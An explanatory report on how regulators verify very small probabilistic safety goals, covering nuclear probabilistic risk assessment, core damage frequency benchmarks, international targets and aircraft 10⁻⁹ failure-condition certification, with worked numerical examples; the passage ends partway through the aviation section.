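# How safety goals stated as very small probabilities are verified, and whether AI regulators could be held to them

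## What is a probabilistic safety goal, and why can it not be observed?

A probabilistic safety goal is a stated maximum probability or frequency for a harmful event. Regulators set such goals for technologies whose accidents can kill many people at once and cannot be ruled out. For example, the American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of one severe fuel-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, written 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Aviation authorities ask that each failure condition that could destroy an airliner occur, on average, less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

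Nobody can watch a single reactor or aircraft for long enough to check figures like these by counting accidents. Engineers instead model how the machine might fail, calculate an accident frequency from the model and compare the result with the goal. A goal that regulators check in this way is a modelled target. For reactors, the calculation is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

### One core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years

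Early American reactor regulation did not use accident probabilities. Regulators assumed pessimistic accidents to estimate an upper bound on the harm to the public. No method for calculating the risk of an ordinary power reactor existed until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975, as Hossein Nourbakhsh recounts in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, urged the NRC to consider numerical goals and drafted a trial set. The NRC published a proposal in 1982, began a two-year evaluation of a revised version in 1983, and issued its final policy in August 1986.

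The 1986 policy begins with two goals in words. Reactors should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical health objectives give these goals a measure:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
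- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If a person's yearly chance of dying in some other accident is 1 in 2,000, the first objective allows the reactor to add at most 1 in 2 million.

The more famous number, 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, is a ceiling on core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of events per reactor-year in which the reactor's fuel overheats and suffers severe damage. The Commission included a version of it in the 1982 proposal because it thought the later steps of a risk calculation, from fuel damage to deaths among people living nearby, were especially uncertain. It kept the figure in 1983 but left it out of the final policy. In 1990, the Commission told its staff that a core damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per year "appears to be a very useful subsidiary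 benchmark". The advisory committee later judged that this ceiling, together with a containment building that fails in no more than one core damage accident in ten, was an adequate substitute for the health objectives.

None of these numbers is a condition of a reactor's licence. The Commission wrote in 1986 that the goals did not replace its regulations and could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision, and NRC staff repeated in 2000 that the policy statement "was not a regulation". In 1990 the Commission explained that the uncertainties in PRA results were still too large for numerical objectives to work as licensing requirements. It wanted to use the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough across all plants. The agency with the longest experience of a modelled target therefore chose, at least at that point, not to enforce it against individual firms.

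### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

In aircraft certification, a catastrophic failure condition is one that engineers expect to cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The ceiling of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to the average probability of each such condition separately.

Regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from past accident rates. Records from earlier generations of airliners suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of those accidents caused by failures of the aircraft's own systems. Regulators therefore set one system-caused accident per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour) as the most a new design should have. They then assumed a round number of 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions per airliner and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹. An aircraft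 with 1,000 such conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would meet every individual limit but have ten times the intended maximum rate of system-caused accidents.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is less extreme than it sounds when applied to a whole fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that a critical system with this failure rate has about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. With a hundred failure conditions, each at that rate, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophic failures on average. They thought the requirement reasonable for this sort of reason, but also pointed out that it excludes software faults, which matters more as software takes over more of the flying.

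*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on meeting its rule for aircraft systems, exempts certain failures of escape equipment and emergency lighting from the rule's failure-probability requirements. The agency believes too many different factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probability, so it asks for particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead.

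### Why testing cannot show attainment

Suppose an engineer runs a system for T hours and sees no failures. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of this result is e^(−λT), which equals 5% when λT = −ln 0.05, or about 3. If the true rate were above 3/T, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/T.

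Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion failure-free hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The reactor benchmark is numerically five orders of magnitude looser, but it is set per year, not per hour, so one reactor would have to run for 30,000 years without core damage to demonstrate it. Pooling data from a whole fleet shortens the wait, but the evidence still arrives long after the regulator had to decide.

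Butler and Finelli made this argument in detail for flight-control computers and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The two NASA researchers took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour, and calculated the expected time to the first failure of a system that just meets it. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years with one unit on test, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. They noted that this kind of equipment is so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

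Butler and Finelli then tried ways around the problem. One was to measure how fast a program improves as its bugs are fixed and project the trend forward. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six stages of bug removal. Even if the trend continued unchanged, which is a generous assumption, the program would reach the required level only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

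Redundancy can produce very small failure probabilities by multiplying larger ones, but only if the failures are independent. For example, three teams could write the same program separately, and the computer could take a majority vote. If each version fails independently on one execution in a million, two or more fail together only about 3 times in a trillion (3p², where p is 10⁻⁶). At one execution per second, this is roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour, and engineers can feasibly test the failure rate of each version. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence, the hourly failure probability could lie anywhere between zero and about 10⁻².

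Even a long test cannot confirm that two highly reliable versions of a program fail independently. If they fail together at a true rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a tester could run the system for a century, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Experimenters have been able to test the assumption on much less reliable programs, where it has performed badly. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence allows. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can expose a bad assumption about joint failures when the error is large, but cannot confirm a good one in the range where the safety goal lies.

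Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no initial opinion about a system should believe after watching it run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their way of representing ignorance, the probability that the system survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a thousand hours without failure justify only even odds that the system will survive the next thousand. Without other evidence, someone would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will survive another billion.

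The remaining option is to use other kinds of evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini examined. One is a developer's good record. If a method of development has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began without an opinion should put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in a row therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next product falls short. Another is mathematical proof, but a proof can contain errors, and it applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but by much less than is needed.

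How far these results apply depends on the system. In Butler and Finelli's example, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. Flight controls, by contrast, take ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that readers had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed numerical limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and the doubts had shifted to other problems, such as whether the test equipment reliably recognises a wrong answer.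 They still maintained that some systems have requirements their makers cannot show they meet before the systems enter service.

### The goal, the estimate and the true frequency

Saying that a reactor "has" a core damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and therefore meets its goal confuses three different quantities. The goal is a number somebody chose. The 2 × 10⁻⁵ is an estimate that analysts calculated from a model of the plant. The true frequency is the rate at which plants in exactly this condition would damage their cores, and nobody knows it.

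Suppose that the analysts overlooked a way for floodwater to disable all the backup power, and that the true frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year, five times the goal. The estimate would still meet the goal. Operating experience at the plant will probably not reveal the error either. A reactor with that true frequency has a 98% chance of running for 40 years without core damage, and a reactor exactly at the goal has a 99.6% chance, so 40 years without core damage would barely help to distinguish them.

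In its 1990 guidance, the Commission observed that the plants in a sample of PRAs appeared to do better than the health objectives required. In the same passage, it refused to use such results as licensing standards because of their uncertainty. These positions are consistent because the Commission was comparing the objectives with estimates of the plants' risk, not with the actual risk.

The word "probability" is also ambiguous. It can mean a long-run frequency, the share of cases in which an event occurs over a very large number of trials. The true frequency above is a probability of this sort. It is a fact about reactors whether or not anyone knows it, although the long run is imaginary for one plant that lasts several decades. Probability can also mean a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something given their evidence. In this sense, two competent analysts can give different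 probabilities for the same reactor even if neither has made an arithmetic error.

On the first reading, the 3/T bound means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would rarely get through the test without failing. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Littlewood and Strigini preferred the second reading because it directly answers questions about the next failure, which is what people care about. They noted that the two readings usually give results within a factor of ten of each other, unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs. For goals as low as 10⁻⁹ the observer has to start with such beliefs, so most of the final number comes from them and not from the test.

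Reactor estimates mix the two meanings. Analysts typically express their beliefs about an unknown frequency and report the average, and the Commission adopted such mean values in 1986. For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that a plant's core damage frequency is 10⁻⁵ and give a 10% chance to 10⁻³. The mean is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of the higher frequency. The plant's estimate is therefore just over the benchmark of 10⁻⁴, even though the analyst is 90% confident that the plant is ten times better than required.

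Some engineers conclude that nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respected considered this a waste of resources that invited self-deception. Others defended certifying aircraft software without demonstrating 10⁻⁹ on the grounds that it could not be demonstrated. Littlewood and Strigini accepted neither position. They argued that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a calculation gives the regulator useful information even if it ends in weak confidence. They wanted every claim about a failure rate to come with a stated level of confidence. But a regulator who follows that advice can still only compare the goal with a model's estimate, which depends partly on what the model's builders believed.

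## How is a reactor shown to meet its core damage goal?

Core damage is too rare for analysts to estimate its frequency by counting past cases. In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), they calculate it from the frequencies of much more common events, such as power cuts, pump failures and failed generator starts, which engineers have recorded at many plants for decades. Outside the United States, a PRA is often called a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA).

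### One accident sequence, worked through

Analysts start by listing initiating events, which interrupt normal operation and force the plant to rely on its safety equipment. Examples are a burst pipe, a fire, an earthquake and a loss of grid power. The analysts estimate how often each event happens per year and draw an event tree for it, with a branch wherever a piece of equipment or an operator could succeed or fail. They use computer simulations of the reactor's temperature and water level to determine which equipment has to work, and how soon.

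Consider a plant that loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. (The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real plant.) The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still gives off heat and the cooling pumps need electricity. The plant has two diesel generators, either of which can supply enough. Each fails with probability 0.03. If both fail, there is a 0.1 probability that nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. If the generators fail independently, the event tree has three paths:

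| Path after the loss of grid power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.03 × 0.9991 | 3.0 × 10⁻² | Fuel stays cool |
| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.0009 × 0.9 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Fuel stays cool |
| Both fail, and power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.0009 × 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Core damage |

The last path would occur about once in 370,000 years, yet engineers could estimate every input from a few decades of records.

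The event tree treats the failure of both generators as a single step. To find its probability, analysts draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works back to its possible causes. Suppose the two generators draw their cooling water from the same pump. If A and B are the generators' own failures and C is a failure of the pump, the backup supply fails when (A or C) and (B or C) occur, which simplifies to C or (A and B).

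These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the whole system to fail. If the pump fails once in 100 demands, it contributes 0.01 to the probability of losing the backup supply, about 11 times as much as the 0.0009 from both generators failing independently. The owner would learn from the fault tree that adding a second pump reduces the risk more than adding a third generator, and this holds even if the final estimate of accident frequency is far off. Real fault trees have thousands of basic failures, so software finds the cut sets and drops those with negligible probabilities.

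### Where the inputs come from

For equipment, analysts usually combine the industry's record with the plant's own by Bayesian updating, which revises an initial belief in light of new data. Suppose the industry's record is 2 failures per 100 generator starts, and the analyst gives it the same weight as 100 starts at the plant. (In statistical terms, this initial belief is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 98.) The plant's generators have failed 4 times in 100 starts. The updated failure probability is (2 + 4)/(100 + 100), or the 0.03 in the example.

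An analyst who gave the industry's record the weight of 1,000 starts would get (20 + 4)/(1,000 + 100), or about 0.022. Because both generators must fail in this sequence, that choice alone would cut the sequence's estimated frequency almost in half.

Some initiating events have never happened, such as the complete rupture of a power reactor's largest cooling pipe. One convention is to count a record with no events in T reactor-years as half an event, which gives a frequency of 0.5/T. For example, 5,000 reactor-years without a rupture would give 10⁻⁴ per year, which is a sixth of the 95% upper bound of 3/T. Analysts can also use calculations of how cracks grow in pipes, or ask panels of specialists for estimates.

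The probability of human error is harder to estimate. Operators may have to diagnose the fault, start a pump by hand or connect another power supply, often under stress. In SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, the analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and multiplies it by factors for the circumstances. Barely adequate time multiplies it by 10 and high stress by 2, which gives 0.2. The choice of factors depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Analysts also can't treat successive errors as independent, because an operator who has misread the situation will probably get the next task wrong too. Simply multiplying the two error probabilities would therefore underestimate the chance of both errors.

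### When the backups fail together

A fault tree shows only the shared parts that analysts have included in it. Two generators can also fail together because a technician made the same mistake on both, because both received contaminated fuel, or because they have the same design defect. Analysts cannot list every possible cause of these common-cause failures, so they estimate what fraction of each component's failures would also disable its duplicate.

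Suppose this share, which engineers call the beta factor, is 5%. Of each generator's failure probability of 0.03, 0.0015 is then common to both and the remaining 0.0285 is independent. The probability that both generators fail becomes:

0.0015 + 0.0285² ≈ 0.0023

Multiplying by 0.03 for the loss of grid power and 0.1 for the failure to restore it gives about 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year. Assuming that one failure in twenty is shared multiplies the frequency of the sequence by about 2.6.

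Common-cause failure also limits how much safety an owner can gain from extra equipment. If failures were independent, a third generator would reduce the frequency by a factor of 33, from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁸. If the shared 5% of failures disables all three generators, adding the third reduces the frequency by only a factor of 1.5, from 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁶.

Analysts estimate beta factors from past failures at many plants, and have to judge which of those events could happen at their own plant. They are better placed than Butler and Finelli found software analysts to be, since diesel generators fail often enough to leave some record of double failures. But the record includes few of them, and the result is sensitive to the beta factor estimated from it. A beta factor of 2% would lower the example's frequency by more than a third, to 4.4 × 10⁻⁶.

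Once the analysts have treated every initiating event in this way, they add up the results:

CDF = Σ (frequency of initiating event × probability that it leads to core damage)

The example sequence contributes 6.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 7% of the 10⁻⁴ benchmark, so 15 sequences of that size would exceed it. The plant's total covers only the sequences that analysts thought to include.

### From core damage to deaths

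A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage. A Level 2 PRA extends to the release of radioactive material from the containment building, and a Level 3 PRA to the harm to people and the environment.

If the containment in the example fails early in one core damage accident in ten, the sequence contributes 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the large early release frequency, which is the frequency of large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate. If such a release gives someone living within a mile a 1% chance of prompt death, that person's yearly risk from the sequence is 6.9 × 10⁻⁹. The American health objective is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year for all sequences together.

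Regulators do not agree on what counts as a large release. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, of more than twenty national regulators and technical organisations. Some countries define a large release by quantity, such as 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, and others by its effects, such as the need to relocate people for a long time. Level 1 and Level 2 assessments are common for operating reactors in the surveyed countries. Level 3 assessments are rarer, with examples in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and South Korea.

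### How the calculation became evidence

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the MIT nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, modelled two American plants and estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that event trees and fault trees were a sound method and that the NRC should use them more. But it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.

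One weak point was the treatment of common-cause failure. When Rasmussen's team did not know how strongly two failures were linked, it estimated the probability of both by taking the geometric mean of the values for complete independence and complete dependence. For the two generators above, those values are 0.0009 and 0.03, so the estimate is about 0.005. This is more than twice the figure from a 5% beta factor, and it is not based on any data on double failures.

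In January 1979, the NRC accepted the review group's criticisms and stopped treating the study's overall risk estimate as reliable. Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators misread what was happening. The accident was much closer to the small leaks and human errors that Rasmussen's team had found important than to the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. It helped restore interest in the method, though one accident could not confirm the study's estimates of accident frequency.

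The NRC returned to the problem in NUREG-1150, a study of five plants completed in 1990. Expert panels judged questions on which there was little data, and the analysts carried the uncertainty through to the results, giving each plant a range of estimates as well as a mean. At the Zion plant in Illinois, the mean core damage frequency was about 3 × 10⁻⁴, largely because a failure of one cooling-water system could disable several safety functions. After the owner made changes to address this, the estimate fell to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The study had identified a specific weakness that the owner could fix without knowing the true frequency.

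In 1995, the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed. PRA was meant to complement the NRC's existing engineering rules and defence in depth, the practice of having several layers of protection in case one fails.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, gives owners a way to use PRA when they ask to change a plant's licence conditions. The owner calculates the core damage frequency with and without the change:

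- An increase below 10⁻⁶ per year counts as very small, and the NRC will normally consider the request.
- An increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ is normally eligible only if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴.
- The NRC does not normally consider larger increases.

The change must also preserve defence in depth and adequate safety margins, and it must comply with the regulations unless the owner requests an exemption. The owner must monitor the change's effects. Gordon and colleagues found that Mexico and Taiwan use the same criteria, and that Spain and Romania use similar ones. Hungary allows no increase in risk from plant changes.

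The difference between two runs of the same model is more reliable than either total, because errors that affect both runs equally cancel out. The comparison does not help if the model is wrong about the part of the plant the owner wants to change. The guide also makes the 10⁻⁴ benchmark matter in practice, because owners have less room to make changes if their plants exceed it.

The NRC still needs a reason to believe the owner's model. Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, the owner can show that the PRA meets a standard written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The standard contains hundreds of requirements on matters such as how to select initiating events and treat common-cause failures. A team of outside specialists, often from other plant owners, equipment suppliers and consultancies, compares the model with the standard and records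 its findings. The owner has to resolve them or explain why they do not affect the decision. NRC staff can then concentrate on the assumptions that matter most to the request instead of reviewing the whole model. Peer reviewers can find a missing failure or a misuse of data, but they cannot compare the final frequency with an observed one. Critics have also questioned the quality of owners' studies.

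The NRC also has its own reference models of American reactors, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which Idaho National Laboratory maintains. NRC staff use them to check owners' results and judge how serious equipment failures are. The models have a common structure and draw on industry-wide data, so staff can more easily spot an unusual assumption in an owner's PRA. But they are not fully independent. Their builders depend on owners for information about each plant and compare their results with the owners' own, so both models may contain the same mistake.

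### Why the Commission kept 10⁻⁴ as a benchmark

While these tools were still in development, the NRC's advisory committee proposed in August 1996 that the Commission make the core damage figure a fundamental safety goal, alongside the goals for human health. The proposal stayed under discussion for almost four years, partly because staff wanted to finish Regulatory Guide 1.174 first.

The change found little support outside the agency. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), the NRC staff's paper to the Commission, describes a public workshop held in November 1999. Industry representatives said the change would create a new and much more conservative goal. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations, and doubted that existing PRAs were valid.

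Travers recommended keeping 10⁻⁴ as a subsidiary objective. He argued mainly that, for most plants, a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ could be stricter than the health objectives. By making that number a fundamental goal, the Commission might in effect raise the required level of safety without having decided to. But he did propose a new qualitative goal, that a severe core damage accident should not occur at an American plant.

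The Commissioners voted in June 2000 to keep 10⁻⁴ as a subsidiary objective, and their individual comments are in the voting record, the NRC's *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000). The chairman, Richard Meserve, agreed with Travers's recommendation but for a different reason. He thought the absolute values of core damage frequencies were uncertain and could be manipulated through subtle changes in assumptions. He said that if the number came to be treated as a limit, there might be "efforts to 'tweak' models to gain compliance". The Commission also rejected the goal stated in words, three votes to two, with Meserve in the minority.

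Meserve cited no case of an owner adjusting a model in this way, so his remark was a prediction about how owners would respond to incentives, though a plausible one. In the generator example, an owner who argued for a beta factor of 2% instead of 5% would cut the sequence's calculated frequency by more than a third, and a reviewer would struggle to prove the owner wrong because so few double failures are on record. The same incentive exists under Regulatory Guide 1.174, although the guide sets other conditions besides a favourable number.

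Most of the advisory committee wanted an upper limit on the frequency of core damage as well as a goal. The NRC would require immediate action at reactors above the limit, about 10⁻³ per year, while owners of reactors below the goal would not have to do anything more. Between the two, the NRC would weigh the costs and benefits of reducing the risk. Meserve saw merit in the idea but thought the agency had too little experience to adopt it. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan and three dissenting committee members also called it premature.

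### Limits, objectives and countries without a number

Other countries have made different choices. The core damage figures below come from the survey that Gordon and colleagues summarised. All are per reactor-year.

| Country | Existing plants | New plants |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶, limit | 10⁻⁶, limit |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴, limit | 10⁻⁵, limit |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁴, limit in law; 10⁻⁵, objective | None listed |
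| Finland | 10⁻⁵, objective | 10⁻⁵, limit |
| France | Improvements towards the objectives for new plants | 10⁻⁵, limit; 10⁻⁶, objective for internal events only |
| China, South Korea | 10⁻⁴, objective | 10⁻⁵, objective |
| Japan, United States | 10⁻⁴, objective | No separate figure |
| Sweden | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, objectives that owners set for themselves | None listed |
| Belgium, Germany, Spain | None | None |

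Several regulators have therefore made the modelled frequency a limit, which the NRC declined to do. It is less clear how strictly they enforce it. Gordon and colleagues list the French and Indian figures as limits in their table, but write in the text that both countries use numerical criteria as "an indicative figure".

The numbers are hard to compare because they don't all cover the same types of accident. France's limit of 10⁻⁵ covers equipment failures, human errors and hazards such as earthquakes, but its objective of 10⁻⁶ leaves out hazards. A plant could meet a strict goal that covers few types of accident and miss a looser one that covers more. Dutch reactors are not necessarily a hundred times safer than American ones, even though the Dutch limit is a hundred times lower than the American benchmark.

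The survey lists no core damage figure for the United Kingdom. The British regulator uses pairs of targets for harm to people, similar to the arrangement that the American advisory committee proposed in 2000. For a person off the site, the upper level for the risk of death is 10⁻⁴ per year and the lower is 10⁻⁶. New facilities should at least meet the upper level, and the regulator generally does not use its resources to seek improvements below the lower one. Between the two levels, owners have to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so even an owner with a favourable estimate has to consider whether a worthwhile improvement is available.

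Dutch and British regulators also set figures for accidents that kill many people. In the Netherlands, an accident that kills n people, for n above 10, may have a frequency of at most 10⁻³/n² per year. For 100 deaths, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per year, which is also the lower British level for an accident of that size.

### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

Core damage frequency suits the large water-cooled reactors for which the NRC developed it, but it may have no clear meaning for a molten salt reactor, whose fuel can be liquid in normal operation. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would work for any reactor technology. The agency published them in March 2026 as Part 53 of its regulations, under the title *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, and they took effect on 29 April. Developers can use Part 53 or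 the older licensing routes.

An earlier draft of Part 53 relied on PRA alone. The final text, *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), lets an applicant use a PRA, "other systematic risk evaluations", or a combination of the two. The plant's owner has to update the analysis at least every five years. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, an assessment by a think tank that supports nuclear power, welcomed the alternatives to PRA because some new designs lack the data and operating history for a full one. But an alternative method does not supply the missing data, so the NRC will still have to decide how much confidence an estimate for an untried design deserves.

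Part 53 also contains no core damage or health figure. The eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires applicants to use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet objectives for them that the NRC finds acceptable. In its replies to public comments, the NRC (2026) said that the health objectives of 1986 are one acceptable choice and core damage frequency is another possible measure, but applicants may propose their own. It added that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". Part 53 therefore changes the legal position of numerical goals. An applicant must have an objective for overall risk and show by analysis that the plant meets it, but the regulation does not fix the objective's value.

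Some commenters thought this left too much open. One called it unrealistic to expect an applicant to invent a risk measure and win approval for it within a single application, given how long the NRC took to develop its own. For this reason, the Breakthrough Institute expects most applicants to fall back on established benchmarks, which would keep the old numbers in use even though the rule doesn't include them.

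Another commenter objected to the term "risk performance objective", arguing that people measure performance but calculate risk figures. The NRC kept the term, replying that it has long treated performance measures as either measurable or calculable. A developer can therefore satisfy a "performance-based" requirement with a modelled result before the reactor has run.

The NRC is also considering wider use of PRA at existing plants. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to revise its regulations and, where feasible, to adopt "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to focus safety assessments on credible risks. In response, the NRC proposed a rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. The accompanying draft guidance would set such thresholds for sorting accidents into categories. Applicants and owners could also propose risk-based criteria to replace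 some engineering requirements.

Under existing rules, owners need NRC approval before making a change that would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of certain accidents or the likelihood of certain equipment failures. The proposal would also let owners use quantitative risk results to show that an increase is minimal. An owner's own calculation could then help determine whether the NRC reviews the change first.

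## How is an aircraft shown to meet the one-in-a-billion target?

An aircraft manufacturer looks at each failure condition separately and shows that the worse its effects would be, the less likely it is. The manufacturer does not combine these into one figure for the whole aircraft, as a reactor's owner does when adding up accident sequences to get a plant's core damage frequency. The US federal aviation regulations set this requirement in 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers most systems on large airliners. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching requirement, CS 25.1309, and a manufacturer that wants both US and EASA approval has to meet both.

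The FAA describes one acceptable way to comply in *System Design and Analysis*, also known as circular 25.1309-1B. Manufacturers may propose other methods.

### From a function to a probability ceiling

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, before they have settled the details of the design. They list what each system does and ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. For example, a blank airspeed display and a display showing a wrong but believable speed are separate failure conditions, because pilots will probably notice the blank display sooner. Engineers also look for combinations of failures that are minor on their own but may be dangerous together.

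They then classify each condition by its severity, which determines the ceiling on its probability:

| Severity | Typical effect | FAA's term for the highest acceptable probability | Ceiling per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
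| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The ceilings are approximate because data on component failures are rarely precise enough for an accurate estimate. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the ceiling, so a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can pass for a catastrophic condition.

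The severity also determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do. Minor conditions need no calculation, and for major ones the good record of similar equipment is often enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis, usually with a fault tree like the ones reactor analysts use. However, the FAA lets engineers rely on judgement alone if a system is very simple and conventional, so some catastrophic conditions count as extremely improbable even though no one has calculated their probability.

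When engineers do calculate a probability, they take failure rates from the service history of the same or similar parts, if they have it. For weather and flight conditions, they can use a list of accepted probabilities in the circular. Some entries have two values. The probability that a flight encounters conditions that require a stall warning is 10⁻² according to in-service observation, but 4 × 10⁻⁶ according to a Dutch study for the FAA. If a failure is dangerous only in those conditions, choosing the lower value makes harm from it look 2,500 times less likely.

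### No single failure may cause a catastrophe

The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. Suppose a valve breaks once in 10 billion flight hours, and the break would destroy the aircraft. That rate is a tenth of the 10⁻⁹ ceiling, but the FAA would still reject the design.

This rule limits the damage from a bad estimate. If the valve breaks a thousand times more often than the engineers thought, an aircraft that depends on it alone is a thousand times more dangerous, but in an aircraft with an independent backup, the backup must fail too before anyone is hurt.

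The FAA allows an exception if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not happen. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for this exception. The FAA advised in 1988 that a single failure could not generally count as extremely improbable, and in 2024 it wrote the prohibition into section 25.1309.

A "single failure" also includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If debris from a burst tyre could cut two hydraulic lines that run side by side, the loss of both counts as a single failure. Engineers therefore search the design for shared causes, checking what is installed close together in each area of the aircraft, what an outside event such as a bird strike or a fire could damage at once, and whether a manufacturing or maintenance mistake could affect several parts.

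### A hidden backup, worked through

In a hypothetical aircraft, a flight control function has an active channel and a backup. Each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and losing both would be catastrophic. The crew would notice at once if the active channel failed, but a failure of the backup is "latent", meaning that it stays hidden until a mechanic inspects the backup.

If mechanics inspect the backup every T hours, the probability that it has already failed rises from zero just after an inspection to about 10⁻⁵ × T just before the next one. The average is half of this. Multiplying the average by the failure rate of the active channel gives the probability per hour of losing both:

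10⁻⁵ × (10⁻⁵ × T / 2)

| Hours between inspections | Average probability that the backup has already failed | Probability of losing both, per flight hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Meets 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | Just meets it |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Misses it |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Misses it |

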